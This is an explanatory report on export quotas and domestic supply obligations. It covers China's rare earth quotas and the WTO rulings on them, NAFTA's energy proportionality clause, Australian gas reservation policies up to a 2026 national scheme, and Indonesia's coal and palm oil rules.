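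In July 2010 China's Ministry of Commerce set the rare earth export quota for the second half of the year at 7,976 tonnes, down from 28,417 tonnes a year earlier, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Cuts Rare Earth Export Quota, May Cause Dispute* (2010). That brought the 2010 total to 30,258 tonnes, 40 percent less than in 2009. In September, during a dispute over a fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coastguard ships, Japanese traders said their supplies were stuck in Chinese ports for a week, according to *Case study Rare earth elements*. China denied interfering.

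The ministry then allowed only 14,508 tonnes for the first half of 2011, which The Northern Miner's *China cuts export quotas for rare earths* reported as a 35 percent cut. Shares in rare earth companies soared. But the full-year quota came to 30,184 tonnes, almost the same as in 2010. The ministry had spread the year's exports more evenly, which buyers could not know because they saw only one batch at a time. The limit did tighten in one way, because from 2011 the quota also covered iron alloys with at least 10 percent rare earths and counted them at full weight.

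### Prices inside and outside China

China's rare earth export quotas fell by more than half between 2005 and 2010, and world prices rose more than sevenfold (Bond and Trachtman, *China–Rare Earths*, 2016). Prices rose most for the cheapest elements. Cerium oxide cost foreign buyers about $4 a kilogram in 2009 and about $100 on average in 2011, and lanthanum oxide, also cheap before, reached about the same price. Because officials counted the quota in tonnes, a kilogram of cerium used up as much of it as a kilogram of dysprosium, which was worth many times more. Exporters would ship cerium only if buyers also paid for the scarce quota it used, and this extra payment, called quota rent, made up most of cerium's foreign price in 2011.

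The quota explains only part of the price rise. An export quota by itself lowers domestic prices, but prices inside China also rose steeply in early 2011, when traders were hoarding and the government was closing illegal mines.

By China's own figures, foreign buyers in 2012 paid 93 percent more than Chinese buyers for dysprosium oxide, 54 percent more for europium oxide and 13 percent more for neodymium metal. China calculated these gaps after subtracting its export duties of 10 to 25 percent and a further 10 percent for exporters' fees. The panel thought this method was likely to understate the gaps.

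### Smuggling and magnets

A June 2012 policy paper from China's State Council compared Chinese and foreign customs records, which gives a rough measure of rare earth smuggling. Foreign customs offices recorded 35 percent more rare earth imports from China than Chinese customs recorded as exports in 2006, 59 percent more in 2007, 36 percent more in 2008 and 120 percent more in 2011. The 2011 gap implies that smugglers shipped about 1.2 tonnes for every tonne that exporters declared. Customs offices classify alloys differently and count cargoes in different months, but such errors are unlikely to account for a gap that large.

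The export quota was only partly to blame for smuggling. Many smugglers sold illegally mined ore, a trade that the mining caps also encouraged. Not all exports above the quota were smuggled. Declared exports reached almost 40,000 tonnes in 2010, well above the quota of 30,258, but AJOT's *China 2010 rare earth exports slip, value rockets* suggests that exporters may have been using up allowances from 2009.

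China told the panel that it needed the quota to catch smugglers, because exporters had to prove where their metal came from. The panel replied that customs officers could check the origin of every shipment without limiting how much legal metal left the country.

The quota covered ore concentrates, oxides, salts, metals and some alloys, but not magnets. Foreign companies could therefore also get around it legally, buying as much Chinese neodymium as they liked if a factory in China had already made it into magnets. China taxed exports of the raw forms and refunded value-added tax on exported magnets. Some Chinese local governments used the supply of rare earths to attract foreign manufacturers. Part of the quota rent therefore went to magnet makers, just as the American ban on crude oil exports had enriched refiners.

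It is unclear how many factories moved to China because of the quotas. China argued that most had moved to be near their customers, before it tightened the quotas in 2008 and 2010. The panel answered that foreign investment fell everywhere after the 2008 financial crisis, so comparing the years before and after proved little.

### What happened to supply

High prices encouraged new mining. The American company Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine in California. Lynas, an Australian company, began mining at Mount Weld and built a processing plant in Malaysia, with $250 million from a Japanese state agency and a trading house. Buyers also used less of the rare earths. Glass polishers recycled cerium, oil refineries put less lanthanum in their catalysts, and magnet makers cut back on dysprosium.

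Rare earth prices peaked in mid-2011 and then collapsed. Cerium oxide averaged about $25 a kilogram outside China in 2012, a quarter of the previous year's price. Chinese exporters shipped only 16,262 tonnes of rare earths in 2012, about half the quota.

A half-used quota does not bind in the usual sense, and China argued that it could not be causing a price gap, but the panel disagreed. Buyers had had a decade to move factories or find substitutes, so demand in 2012 was partly a result of the restrictions. Smugglers met some of the remaining demand, and export duties reduced it further. Exporters with quota left could also charge more, because rivals who had used up theirs could not undercut them. These are good reasons to doubt that the quota was harmless, but they do not show how much of the 2012 price gap it caused. It is similarly hard to measure the effect of any export cap that buyers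 and sellers have had years to adjust to.

Only part of the new supply lasted. Molycorp went bankrupt in June 2015 and closed Mountain Pass. Lynas survived, partly because its Japanese lenders let it repay later. Mines outside China produced about 15 percent of the world's rare earths in 2015, up from about 3 percent in 2010, but China still did nearly all the processing of the scarcer heavy elements. When new owners reopened Mountain Pass in 2018, they sent its ore to China for processing. Japan kept paying for alternatives after prices fell, and China's share of its rare earth imports dropped from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the decade. An importing government that wants lasting independence apparently has to keep supporting new suppliers after the shortage ends.

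After losing the WTO case, China abolished its export quota in January 2015 and its export duties that May. Declared exports rose by about a quarter that year, though some of the increase may be metal that would otherwise have been smuggled. China kept its caps on mining and processing, which limit supply to both domestic and foreign buyers.

### What trade law allows

Article XI:1 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, forbids governments to restrict exports by quotas, licences or any measure other than duties, taxes or charges. The treaty allows several exceptions.

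| Provision | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article XI:2(a) | Temporary limits to prevent or relieve a critical shortage | The good is food or otherwise essential to the exporting country |
| Article XX(g) | Measures related to conserving exhaustible natural resources | They work together with limits on home production or consumption |
| Article XX(i) | Limits that keep materials for home processors while a government plan holds the home price below the world price | They do not increase the home industry's exports or protection |
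| Article XX(j) | Measures essential for obtaining or distributing goods in short supply | All members are entitled to an equitable share of international supply |
| Article XXI | Measures a government considers necessary for its essential security | They concern nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or respond to war or another international emergency |

A government relying on Article XX must also apply its measure without arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination and without disguising a trade restriction.

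The first big case concerned Chinese limits on nine raw materials, including bauxite, coke and zinc. China defended its quota on one grade of bauxite, used to line furnaces, as relief for a critical shortage. In January 2012 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, rejected that defence because the exception for critical shortages covers only temporary limits. The quota had been in place for about a decade and seemed likely to stay until the bauxite ran out. Under the ruling, however, governments can still use the exception before a shortage arrives and without fixing an end date in advance, and an industrial input can count as essential.

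The Appellate Body also held that China could not use the Article XX exceptions to defend its export duties. Most WTO members may tax exports, but when China joined, it promised to give up nearly all such taxes. Bond and Trachtman object that nobody has offered a policy reason why a quota should qualify for the exceptions when a duty does not.

The United States, the European Union and Japan brought the rare earths case in March 2012. China conceded that its quota broke Article XI:1 but defended it as conservation under Article XX(g). Apart from an argument about smuggling, China mainly argued that the quota signalled to foreigners that they should look for other supplies, protected Chinese factories from sudden foreign buying, and let China divide a scarce resource fairly.

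The panel accepted in 2014 that a quota could send such a warning. But the same quota lowered prices in China, which encouraged Chinese companies to use more rare earths, and China had no mechanism to prevent that. The panel treated protection against sudden buying as industrial policy, which China could pursue under the exception for temporary shortages. It also ruled that a government may decide how much ore to leave in the ground, but that conservation gives it no right to divide the metal between domestic and foreign buyers once it is on the market.

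China's domestic limits did not help its case. The mining cap for 2012 was 93,800 tonnes, although legal miners had extracted only 84,943 tonnes in 2011, and China gave no evidence that demand would exceed the cap. Chinese buyers could also take any of the export quota that exporters left unused. The panel called this "consumption assurance" for domestic users. On appeal, the Appellate Body held that Article XX(g) does not separately require even-handed treatment of domestic and foreign buyers, but it still ruled against the quota.

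The ruling came too late to help most buyers. Prices had collapsed in 2011 and 2012, the quota stayed until 2015, and WTO remedies do not compensate for past losses.

### The Indonesian nickel ruling

Indonesia has banned exports of nickel ore since January 2020 and requires companies to process the ore at home. In November 2022 a WTO panel ruled that both measures broke Article XI:1. Indonesia had argued that it faced a critical shortage. According to *Risky Futures* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2024), the panel found that Indonesia had not shown that nickel ore was essential to it or that a critical shortage was imminent, and that the restrictions were not temporary. The ruling makes it harder to use the shortage exception to build up a processing industry.

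Indonesia appealed in December 2022. The Appellate Body had no members because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the appeal left the ruling without legal force, as World Trade Scanner's *Indonesia Appeals Panel Report on Nickel Ore Case* reported.

According to the US Trade Representative's office, the EU's original complaint also covered domestic market obligations, which tie exports to home sales. But the panel ruled only on the ban and the processing requirement.

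Importing countries can also respond with duties. The EU put extra duties on Indonesian stainless steel, partly because it considered the steelmakers' cheap nickel ore a subsidy. Indonesia challenged the duties and won in October 2025, in a case that also involved Chinese financing and tax breaks, according to World Trade Scanner's *EU Loses Case*. An indexed cap exposes a country to the same kind of subsidy complaint because it also lowers the price that home manufacturers pay.

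### A ratio that protected foreign buyers

The 1988 free trade agreement between Canada and the United States used a ratio to protect the importing country instead. Under its proportionality clause, a government that restricted energy exports could not reduce the other country's usual share of its supply. The clause became a major issue in that year's Canadian election, according to CHAT News Today's *NAFTA energy clause draws criticism from Canadian voices*. American negotiators wanted it because Canada's national energy programme of 1980 had put Canadian supply first. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 repeated the clause but exempted Mexico.

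Article 605 of the *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)* (Global Affairs Canada) based a partner's usual share of total supply on the most recent 36 months. Total supply meant all shipments to home and foreign users, including those from stocks and imports. If the partner's usual share was *s*, exports to it had to be at least *s* times total supply. An indexed cap instead limits exports to *a*/(1 + *a*) times total supply.

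Suppose Canada produces 100 barrels and normally sends 60 to the United States. If output falls to 80 and Canada restricts exports, it must still let the United States buy 48, the same 60 percent share. An indexed cap of 0.5, which limits exports to half the amount kept at home, would allow fewer than 27. Canada could have complied with both rules only if the cap ratio had been at least 1.5.

The clause protected only a share of supply, so exports could fall along with output, although some accounts treat it as a guarantee of past export volumes. It applied only when a government restricted exports, so Canadian companies remained free to sell elsewhere. It also barred the exporting government from using licences, fees or minimum prices to charge foreigners more, and from disrupting the normal mix of products, for example by sending only crude oil and keeping the petrol. Another article limited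 national security exceptions mostly to military supply, armed conflict and nuclear matters.

Neither government ever used the clause, according to testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), so its history doesn't show how such a floor would work in a shortage. The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA in 2020, omits the clause. *New Nafta Drops Relic of Energy Crises Past Assuring Oil Exports* (Nussbaum, 2018) links the change to record American oil output, which had made Canadian supply seem less vital.

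### Could a ratio that favours home buyers pass?

An indexed cap almost certainly breaks Article XI:1, because it limits exports and is not a tax. Most WTO members could lawfully impose the equivalent export tax, though other governments might challenge the subsidy to domestic sales that would have to go with it.

The shortage exception is the best defence for a cap on food or medicine exports. A government could rely on it during a real emergency if it ended the cap when supplies recovered. A cap set as a ratio may look more reasonable than a ban because some exports continue. But the bauxite ruling suggests that a cap meant to last for years would fail, however sensible its ratio.

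The conservation exception is a poor fit for export caps tied to home sales, because such caps do not limit extraction and they reward companies for selling more at home. The exception for price stabilisation would also be hard to use if the cap gave home manufacturers cheaper inputs and so an advantage over foreign rivals. The exception for goods in short supply is more promising if the government sets the cap at foreign buyers' usual share, as the proportionality clause did. A cap chosen to favour home buyers would be hard to call equitable.

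The American chip cap also faces a problem under GATT Article XIII, because it singles out one destination. The article requires a government that limits exports to one country to limit them similarly to all others, so the cap depends on the security exception. The United States says each government judges its own security needs. WTO panels disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russian limits on transit, and in 2022, in cases about American steel and aluminium tariffs. They held that a panel may at least check whether an international emergency exists.

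The United States appealed the 2022 rulings, which left them unresolved, like the nickel ruling. A successful complaint against the chip cap would probably be left unresolved too. A government that objects to the cap therefore has little to gain from the WTO and more to gain by restricting its own exports, as China has done in response to American chip rules.

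## Gas reserved for Australian users since 2006

Since 2006, the state of Western Australia (WA) has required exporters of liquefied natural gas (LNG) to reserve gas equal to 15 percent of their LNG for local users. This is a domestic market obligation (DMO), which sets how much exporters must make available at home, whereas China's quota fixed how many tonnes of rare earths could leave the country. WA ships about two thirds of Australia's LNG, which is natural gas chilled to about −160°C so that tankers can carry it.

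The east coast, where most Australians live, had no general reservation when its export plants opened in 2015. The federal parliament did not pass one until November 2026. No pipeline links the east and west coasts, so they allow a rare comparison of gas exporting with and without a reservation.

### How the 15 percent works

Western Australia's policy grew out of a 1979 deal to develop the North West Shelf gas fields. The state built a pipeline to the south, and its electricity commission agreed to buy gas for 20 years, according to *Inquiry into the WA Domestic Gas Policy* (2025), a submission by the state's industry department, JTSI. In 2006 the state made access to land for new LNG plants conditional on reserving gas for the domestic market. Officials set the share at 15 percent to match their estimate of the state's future needs.

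The duty comes from contracts, since the state has never passed a general law on it. Before a project starts, the developer signs an agreement to reserve the gas, to build or gain access to the equipment needed to deliver it locally, and to market it in good faith. Buyers and sellers negotiate prices in private. The terms vary a good deal, and the DomGas Alliance, a group of WA gas users, points out that the Gorgon and Wheatstone projects have fixed commitments instead of a percentage. The policy does not apply to Shell's Prelude plant, which floats offshore, because it covers only gas that comes ashore in WA.

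The state applies the 15 percent to LNG exports, so an exporter may ship about 6.7 units for each unit it reserves. The conversion formula for DMOs gives 5.7, but that would be right only if the 15 percent applied to total output. The agreement for the Waitsia field shows that exports are the base. Its owners may export 7.5 million tonnes of LNG, which holds about 410 petajoules (PJ) of energy, roughly what the whole state uses in a year. They must supply local users with 62 PJ, or 15 percent of the energy exported. Either ratio is more than ten times the 0.5 in the American chip rule.

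The WA Government's *WA Domestic Gas Policy* gives exporters the whole life of a project to meet their commitment, although the state expects them to aim for regular supply. Exporters benefit from delaying local supply whenever foreign buyers pay more. If a plant makes LNG at a constant rate for 30 years and supplies only 8 percent to local users in the first half, it must supply 22 percent in the second half to average 15 percent.

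### How much exporters delivered

A state parliamentary committee opened an inquiry in June 2023, when the market was tightening and gas users were complaining that producers held gas back. Its interim report in February 2024 found that exporters had supplied about 8 percent on average, roughly half of what the policy called for, according to a summary by the law firm HopgoodGanim, *WA's Domestic Gas Policy is no longer fit-for-purpose* (2024). The committee thought that some producers were keeping to the letter of their agreements but ignoring the spirit of the policy.

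Project figures in the WA Government's *Implementing the WA Domestic Gas Policy* show how uneven the deliveries were.

| Project | Commitment (PJ) | Supplied by end of 2022 (PJ) | Share supplied | Supplying or committed since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorgon | 2,000 | 387 | 19% | 2016 |
| Wheatstone | 1,530 | 209 | 14% | 2019 |
| North West Shelf (2015 agreement) | 703 | 149 | 21% | 2016 |
| Pluto | 390 | 23 | 6% | 2017 |
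| Waitsia | 62 | 21 | 34% | 2020 |

Most of these projects have decades to run, so a low share does not prove a breach. Pluto's low share is harder to excuse. Its commitment works out at 0.115 PJ a day, which would have come to about 237 PJ from May 2017 to the end of 2022, ten times what local users got. Woodside, which operates the plant, had installed equipment for only about 0.04 PJ a day. At that pace the rest of the commitment would take 25 years to deliver, but the remaining reserves would last only about eight years at full export rates. The agreement obliges Woodside to supply gas only where that is commercially viable, and the state never published the viability test it promised in 2011. During the inquiry Woodside agreed to send more of Pluto's gas to local users through another plant.

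WA did not run short in these years, because other supply filled the gap. If every LNG plant in the table ran at capacity and supplied 15 percent, local users would get about 380 PJ a year, most of what they need, compared with about 200 PJ at 8 percent. Fields that sell only within WA provided much of the rest, as did the North West Shelf under older contracts that do not count towards its 2015 commitment.

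The committee's final report, in August 2024, was milder. Lagging producers had improved their deliveries, according to *Major changes proposed to WA Domestic Gas Policy* (Rowell, Salter and Coci, 2024). The committee proposed keeping the 15 percent share for existing projects but basing the share for new ones on forecast shortages. It expected a shortage of more than 0.35 PJ a day by 2032, over a quarter of current use. The WA Government (2024) kept 15 percent for all offshore projects and only "noted" a proposal to renegotiate weak agreements, but it began publishing a yearly statement of each exporter's progress.

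In *Strong reservations*, a paper for the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, Reeve, Wood and colleagues (2026) note that an exporter that misses its commitment can go on exporting. They add that the agreements differ so much, and so little about them is disclosed, that outsiders cannot tell who is complying. Exporters do not lose export rights automatically, as companies under an indexed cap do, so the ratio of 6.7 describes what they have promised more than a limit on their exports.

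### The east coast without a reservation

For about 50 years the south-eastern cities bought cheap gas, mostly from fields in Bass Strait, off Victoria. In 2015 three groups of companies began exporting LNG from Gladstone in Queensland under 20-year contracts with Asian buyers. Queensland could reserve individual gas fields for local use, but no government required the exporters as a group to supply the home market.

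Two of the three groups had promised foreign buyers more gas than the proven reserves in their own fields. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission found in 2016 that they made up the difference by buying gas that had previously gone to southern users. Factories that sought new contracts between 2012 and 2014 told the commission that they received few offers or none.

Local prices then followed world prices, because a producer with access to an export plant will not sell at home for less than the export price minus the cost of liquefying and shipping the gas. East coast wholesale gas had long cost roughly A$3 to A$4 a gigajoule (a millionth of a petajoule), but by 2017 industrial buyers were commonly paying A$8 to A$10. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, spot prices rose so far that the market operator imposed an emergency limit of A$40, while spot buyers in WA were paying well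 under A$10.

The reservation probably explains part of that difference, since companies cannot export the gas they have set aside for WA to get a higher price. But WA also had ample supply after two large projects with local gas plants opened between 2016 and 2019. Contract prices there had risen steeply in the late 2000s, when the reservation was already in force, and the state parliament held an inquiry into them in 2010. Most WA gas is sold under confidential contracts, so the published spot prices cover only a small part of the market.

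### The 2017 threat and the 2022 price cap

In 2017 the federal government created the Australian Domestic Gas Security Mechanism. If officials forecast a shortfall, the resources minister may restrict LNG exports until the domestic market has enough gas. The mechanism is a form of export authorisation with no fixed ratio. The government assured Western Australia that its exporters would stay outside it.

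No minister has used the power. In October 2017 the three Gladstone exporters signed a Heads of Agreement, a voluntary deal to offer uncontracted gas to Australian buyers before selling it abroad. In August 2022, with another shortfall forecast, the minister gave notice that she might use the power, and within weeks the exporters signed a new agreement and offered more gas. Both sides had reason to avoid export limits, which could have forced exporters to break contracts with Asian customers, some of which own shares in the plants.

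The threat's effect is hard to judge. The market operator predicted a gap of 54 PJ for 2018 that never appeared, but producers often respond to such warnings even without a threat. The exporters' net contribution to the home market peaked in 2018, at 90 PJ, according to Reeve and colleagues. It then declined, and since 2023 the exporters have bought more gas from the home market than they have sold to it. The agreement required only that local offers not exceed export prices, so it could secure supply without making gas cheaper.

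In December 2022 the government capped the price of new wholesale gas contracts on the east coast at A$12 a gigajoule. A mandatory Gas Market Code took over the cap in 2023 and allowed exemptions for producers that promised to supply local users, which in effect brought back a DMO. East coast prices stayed far below their 2022 peak, but world LNG prices had also fallen sharply, so the cap was not the only cause.

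### The national scheme of 2026

An official review in December 2025 concluded that these measures had helped avert shortages but had not put steady downward pressure on prices. It recommended a gas reservation, and the government announced one on 22 December. The plan changed several times over the following year.

| Date | Share of gas | Duty starts | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 15 to 25 percent | 2027 | Contracts signed by 22 December 2025 are safe |
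| May 2026 | 20 percent of LNG exports | 1 July 2027 | Exporters must supply gas, since an offer no longer counts |
| September 2026 | Up to 20 percent | 1 January 2028 | The energy regulator sets the share each exporter owes |
| November 2026 | Up to 20 percent | 1 January 2028 | Parliament passes the law and exempts WA |

The percentage applies to exports, so at the full 20 percent an exporter may ship five units for each unit it supplies at home. Newspapers often describe the requirement as 20 percent of production, which would allow only four. In an example in the federal energy and industry departments' *Domestic Gas Reservation Scheme Draft Design Framework* (DCCEEW and DISR, 2026), an exporter that ships 100 PJ needs about 128 PJ of gas, of which 20 PJ goes to local buyers and 8 PJ is used in liquefaction.

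An exporter that ships 100 PJ but sells only 5 PJ at home is 15 PJ short. Ignoring the gas that liquefaction uses, it needs to divert only 12.5 PJ, because each unit it keeps at home also reduces its duty. It would then export 87.5 PJ and supply 17.5 PJ at home, a fifth of its exports.

Existing contracts limit how much gas the scheme can deliver at first. In 2026 the Gladstone exporters needed 1,297 PJ for their contracts and had 146 PJ left over. A 20 percent duty on the total would be 289 PJ, about twice the gas they were free to divert. Reeve and colleagues had wanted the government to calculate the duty on all exports, including contracted gas, and let companies choose how to find the gas. They estimated that a duty on uncontracted gas alone would yield 14 PJ a year until the mid-2030s.

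The May draft based a company's duty on its total exports but allowed ministers to reduce the duty, even to zero, if the company showed it could not comply without breaking a protected contract. Contract extensions signed after the cut-off date get no protection. Allens (2026), an Australian law firm, therefore expected the scheme to capture little gas at first and much more as the protected contracts ran out.

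Under the September changes, the Australian Energy Regulator sets the reserved share, up to the ceiling, so that the east coast has about 110 percent of the gas it is likely to need, according to Gulf Times' *Australia softens gas reserve rule for LNG exporters* (2026). If home demand falls, the regulator can lower the share and let exporters ship more, whereas a fixed ratio would become more restrictive. But this makes exports depend on a forecast, and Australian gas forecasts have often been wrong.

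Officials also tried to stop exporters from meeting the duty with gas that local users would have received anyway. An exporter may count another producer's gas only if it is additional, for example because the exporter paid to develop a new field, but its own local sales under older contracts count. Two of the Gladstone plants supply more gas to the home market than they take from it, so they start with an advantage over the third, which Santos operates.

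In October, after industry lobbying, the government agreed to curb the minister's power to change the percentage (The Queenslander, *Gas lobby gets its wish as Labor changes reserve scheme*, 2026). It exempted Western Australia in November, and the opposition then let the bill through (The Straits Times, *Australian Parliament passes government plan to reserve 20% of LNG*, 2026). Exporters will need licences from 1 January 2027, a year before the supply duty begins. Because the September version had also largely spared the Northern Territory, the scheme applies mainly to the three plants at Gladstone.

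### Reactions in Japan and South Korea

Japan bought 32 percent of Australia's LNG in 2024 and South Korea 15 percent. Both governments worried that a reservation would discourage new projects and reduce later supply, according to *Australian gas reservation plan worries top Asian importers* (Pearlman, 2026). Australian officials travelled to both countries to reassure them that existing contracts were safe. Two analysts Pearlman interviewed thought the buyers had little to fear. One, Kevin Morrison of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis, argued that Australian demand was falling as households and power companies switched to renewable energy and batteries.

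Some foreign buyers also own parts of the Gladstone plants. Korea Gas, China's Sinopec and France's TotalEnergies learned in May that each might individually have to supply gas to local customers (Macdonald-Smith, 2026, *Overseas gas giants 'appalled' by forced supply under Albanese plan*). Japanese investors had complained before. In 2023 the head of Inpex, which runs the Ichthys plant at Darwin, accused Australia of "quietly quitting" the LNG business.

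The buyers lobbied, but none is known to have restricted trade in return. Protecting old contracts probably helped, because it left the buyers' current supplies alone. Australia also had reasons to avoid a dispute in 2026, when it was seeking petrol and diesel from Asian suppliers during the fuel shortage.

### Does a reservation deter drilling?

Australian Energy Producers, the industry's lobby group, warned in September 2026 that a deliberate oversupply would push down prices and discourage new fields. Amplitude Energy, which sells only within Australia, had called the first version of the scheme ruinous for its projects, though it found the revised one "more workable than feared". Woodside said whether it drilled new wells in the Gippsland basin, off Victoria, would depend on the scheme's design, according to Argus Media's *Australia reservation scheme to shape new gas* (2026). Companies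 have an interest in making such claims during a consultation, but the Grattan Institute, which supports a reservation, was also worried about oversupply.

The worry is strongest for producers that do not export. Suppose the home price is half of what an exporter earns abroad after costs. At the 20 percent rate, the exporter sells one sixth of its gas at the lower price, so its revenue falls by about 8 percent. A producer with no export plant sells everything at the lower price and receives no compensation. Reeve and colleagues proposed tradable certificates for local sales, but only exporters would have received them. The final scheme offers smaller producers a different kind of help by letting exporters meet part of their duty through payments for new local fields.

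Santos asked the government to copy WA and require only that exporters offer gas on commercial terms. That would reduce the risk to investors, but the WA inquiry had found that one of the main loopholes was that exporters could offer gas without supplying it.

Manufacturers reply that they invest too, and that a fertiliser or chemical plant needs gas for decades at a price it can afford. The WA government told the federal government in 2020 that its policy worked well and that a national scheme should not interfere with it. Wheatstone and Scarborough both went ahead after 2006 with commitments to supply gas locally, and Woodside has sold much of Scarborough's reserved gas to a planned urea plant. The east coast struggled to replace its southern fields during a decade without a reservation policy, so drilling there had other problems. None of this shows how much more gas the companies would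 have developed without the rule.

WA's treatment of its onshore fields is better evidence that tight limits can deter drilling. In 2020 the state barred the owners of these fields from exporting through the local pipeline network, apart from rare exceptions, and in 2023 it ruled out new exceptions. In 2024, with a shortage forecast, the WA Government let new and expanding onshore projects export up to 20 percent of their output until the end of 2030, saying this would "help stimulate new gas developments". These producers may export up to 0.25 units of gas for every unit they supply domestically, while the offshore exporters may export 6.7.

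## Indonesia's coal and palm oil ratios since 2018

Indonesia exports more thermal coal and more palm oil than any other country, and it has tied exports of both to domestic sales. When sellers supplied too little at home, the government stopped exports of coal in January 2022 and of palm oil that April, a step Western Australia never took. Since May 2022, palm oil companies have had to supply cooking oil to Indonesian buyers to get export permits. Apart from the American chip rule, this requirement is the closest any large exporter has come to a true indexed cap.

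### Coal: a quarter of output at a fixed price

Indonesian miners have had a domestic market obligation (DMO) since 2009, but it had little force until 2018. That year the energy ministry set it at 25 percent of output and capped the price of coal for power stations at $70 a tonne, with lower caps for lower-grade coal. The price cap protected PLN, the state electricity company, whose tariffs the government had frozen. Both terms still applied in June 2026, according to Mining Weekly's *Indonesia's energy minister says government working to secure coal supply* (2026). A miner that sells a quarter of its output at home may export the other three quarters, so the cap ratio is 3.

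Under the first penalty, a miner that fell short could produce no more the following year than four times what it had sold at home. Miners could make up a shortfall by buying the surplus of companies that had sold more than their share. The rules caused little trouble while coal was cheap. For much of 2019 and 2020 the Indonesian benchmark price was below $70, so the price cap cost miners nothing, and the government waived the 2020 penalties because of the pandemic.

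In November 2021 the benchmark coal price reached $215 a tonne. A miner gave up about $145 on each tonne sold to PLN, and deliveries largely stopped. The ministry had already suspended exports by 34 miners in August and introduced a fine equal to the gap between the export price and the capped price for every tonne a miner failed to deliver. The fine removes the whole gain from exporting too much only if officials collect it.

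Fewer than 100 coal companies met their full domestic sales duty in 2021, and several hundred sold almost nothing at home. Indonesia still came within a few percent of its target because a few large miners supplied most of the coal. Many small miners dig grades that PLN's boilers cannot burn. A duty set as a share of output can also exceed domestic demand. Home buyers used only about 22 percent of Indonesia's output that year, so the miners could not all have sold the required 25 percent at home.

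### The coal export ban of January 2022

At the end of December 2021 PLN warned that about 20 power stations were close to running out of coal. Miners had delivered 35,000 tonnes, less than 1 percent of the 5.1 million the government had told them to supply, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. On 31 December the ministry banned all coal exports for a month, including those of miners that had met their supply obligation.

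Japan, South Korea and the Philippines asked Indonesia to lift the ban. Japan's ambassador argued that Japanese buyers took high-grade coal that Indonesian power stations did not use. The government began releasing already-loaded ships after about ten days, then let miners that had met their domestic supply duty resume exports, and ended the ban at the start of February. None of the three countries is known to have retaliated. Indonesia exported more coal in 2022 than in 2021, partly because buyers rushed for fuel after Russia invaded Ukraine.

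The ban refilled PLN's stocks within weeks, after the ratio had failed to do so in a year. But the ban also punished companies that had complied with the ratio, which weakened miners' reason to comply.

### Enough coal on paper

Indonesian miners sold 254 million of their 790 million tonnes of coal at home in 2025, or 32 percent, according to Indonesia Miner's *Coal DMO Increased but Supply Remains Tight for Power Plants* (2026). They sold about 2.1 tonnes abroad for each tonne at home, well within the limit of 3, yet several power stations had only 10 to 15 days of coal left. Sales to any domestic buyer count toward the requirement, while the $70 price cap applies to power stations, so miners prefer customers such as metal smelters that pay the market price.

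The government then cut the 2026 production quota to about 600 million tonnes to raise the export price. Officials expected this to push the domestic share above 30 percent, according to Petromindo's *MEMR grants 100% coal quotas to PKP2B Gen-1 and SOEs* (2026). The ministry ordered miners to keep 212 million tonnes at home, according to ANTARA's *Govt steps up oversight on domestic coal quotas* (2026). That would leave at most 388 million tonnes for export, down from as much as 536 million in 2025, and implies a cap ratio of about 1.8.

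PLN still lacked contracts for 20 million tonnes of coal in June 2026, according to Karyza (2026), *Govt may increase coal price cap to address PLN supply shortage*. Argus Media attributed the gap to coal quality. PLN blends low-grade coal with medium-grade coal to keep its boilers running well. Miners had met their domestic supply obligation with low-grade coal and probably exported the better coal, which the obligation encourages because it counts only tonnes. The government considered raising the price cap because medium-grade coal was becoming more expensive to mine.

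Java had blackouts that month, and critics blamed the production cuts. The energy minister blamed technical faults, and PLN's president blamed technical faults at two large power stations, according to Energy Connects' *Indonesia Orders Miners to Provide More Coal Amid Blackouts*. Both men had reason to deny a coal shortage, and the cause remains uncertain.

### Palm oil in early 2022

Indonesians fry much of their food in palm oil, and by December 2021 a litre cost more than 20,000 rupiah (about $1.40). The government responded by requiring exporters, from 27 January 2022, to sell 20 percent of their planned exports domestically for no more than 9,300 rupiah a kilogram for crude palm oil and 10,300 for olein, the liquid part that becomes cooking oil, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Indonesia imposes domestic market obligation for sales of crude palm oil* (2022). From February, it also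 capped shop prices at 11,500 rupiah a litre for unbranded oil and 14,000 for the best brands.

The 20 percent home-supply duty applied to exports, which makes the cap ratio 5, although some accounts apply it to output, which would make the ratio 4. The regulation that created the duty, the Ministry of Trade's *Peraturan Menteri Perdagangan Nomor 08 Tahun 2022* (2022), made export permits depend on home quantities and prices but left the numbers to a senior official, and the percentages came in separate decrees. Global Trade Alert's *Indonesia* (2022) records that Decree 129 of February set the duty at 20 percent of export volume. Decree 170 raised it to 30 percent of export volume from 10 March, according to Global Trade Alert, so the cap ratio fell from 5 to 3.3. The ministry also divided home deliveries by exports when it checked compliance.

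The trade minister, Muhammad Lutfi, said the 30 percent duty would last at least six months (Suratman 2022, *Indonesia tightens export curbs on palm oil, derivatives via 30% DMO*), but it lasted about a week. He abolished the price ceilings on packaged oil on 16 March and announced the end of the duty a day later. The ministry then deleted the article on which the duty was based. The government instead raised the maximum levy on crude palm oil exports from $175 to $375 a tonne and used the money to subsidise unbranded cooking oil, which still had a price ceiling of 14,000 rupiah a litre. The levy and subsidy openly taxed exporters to subsidise domestic buyers, which a ratio does implicitly.

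### Why the shops ran out

Indonesians queued for cooking oil in February and March 2022, although the country had produced 51.3 million tonnes of palm oil in 2021, exported 34.2 million and used only 8.9 million for domestic cooking oil. The shortage had little to do with the amount of oil in the country, or even with the amount that companies reported selling there. Between mid-February and 8 March, the ministry counted about 574,000 tonnes set aside for domestic buyers, equal to 20.7 percent of the 2.77 million tonnes exported. Companies had reportedly distributed 416,000 tonnes of that, while the country needed about 327,000 tonnes a month.

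The price ceiling explains most of the gap between these reports and the empty shelves. Wholesalers had to sell oil worth 20,000 rupiah a litre for 14,000 or less, unless they waited for the rule to change, sold it to food factories off the books, or smuggled it abroad. Distributors held back supply, according to the Lowy Institute, and households expecting shortages bought more than usual. In 2023 Indonesia's competition commission fined seven cooking oil producers for restricting supply during this period, but did not find that they had fixed prices.

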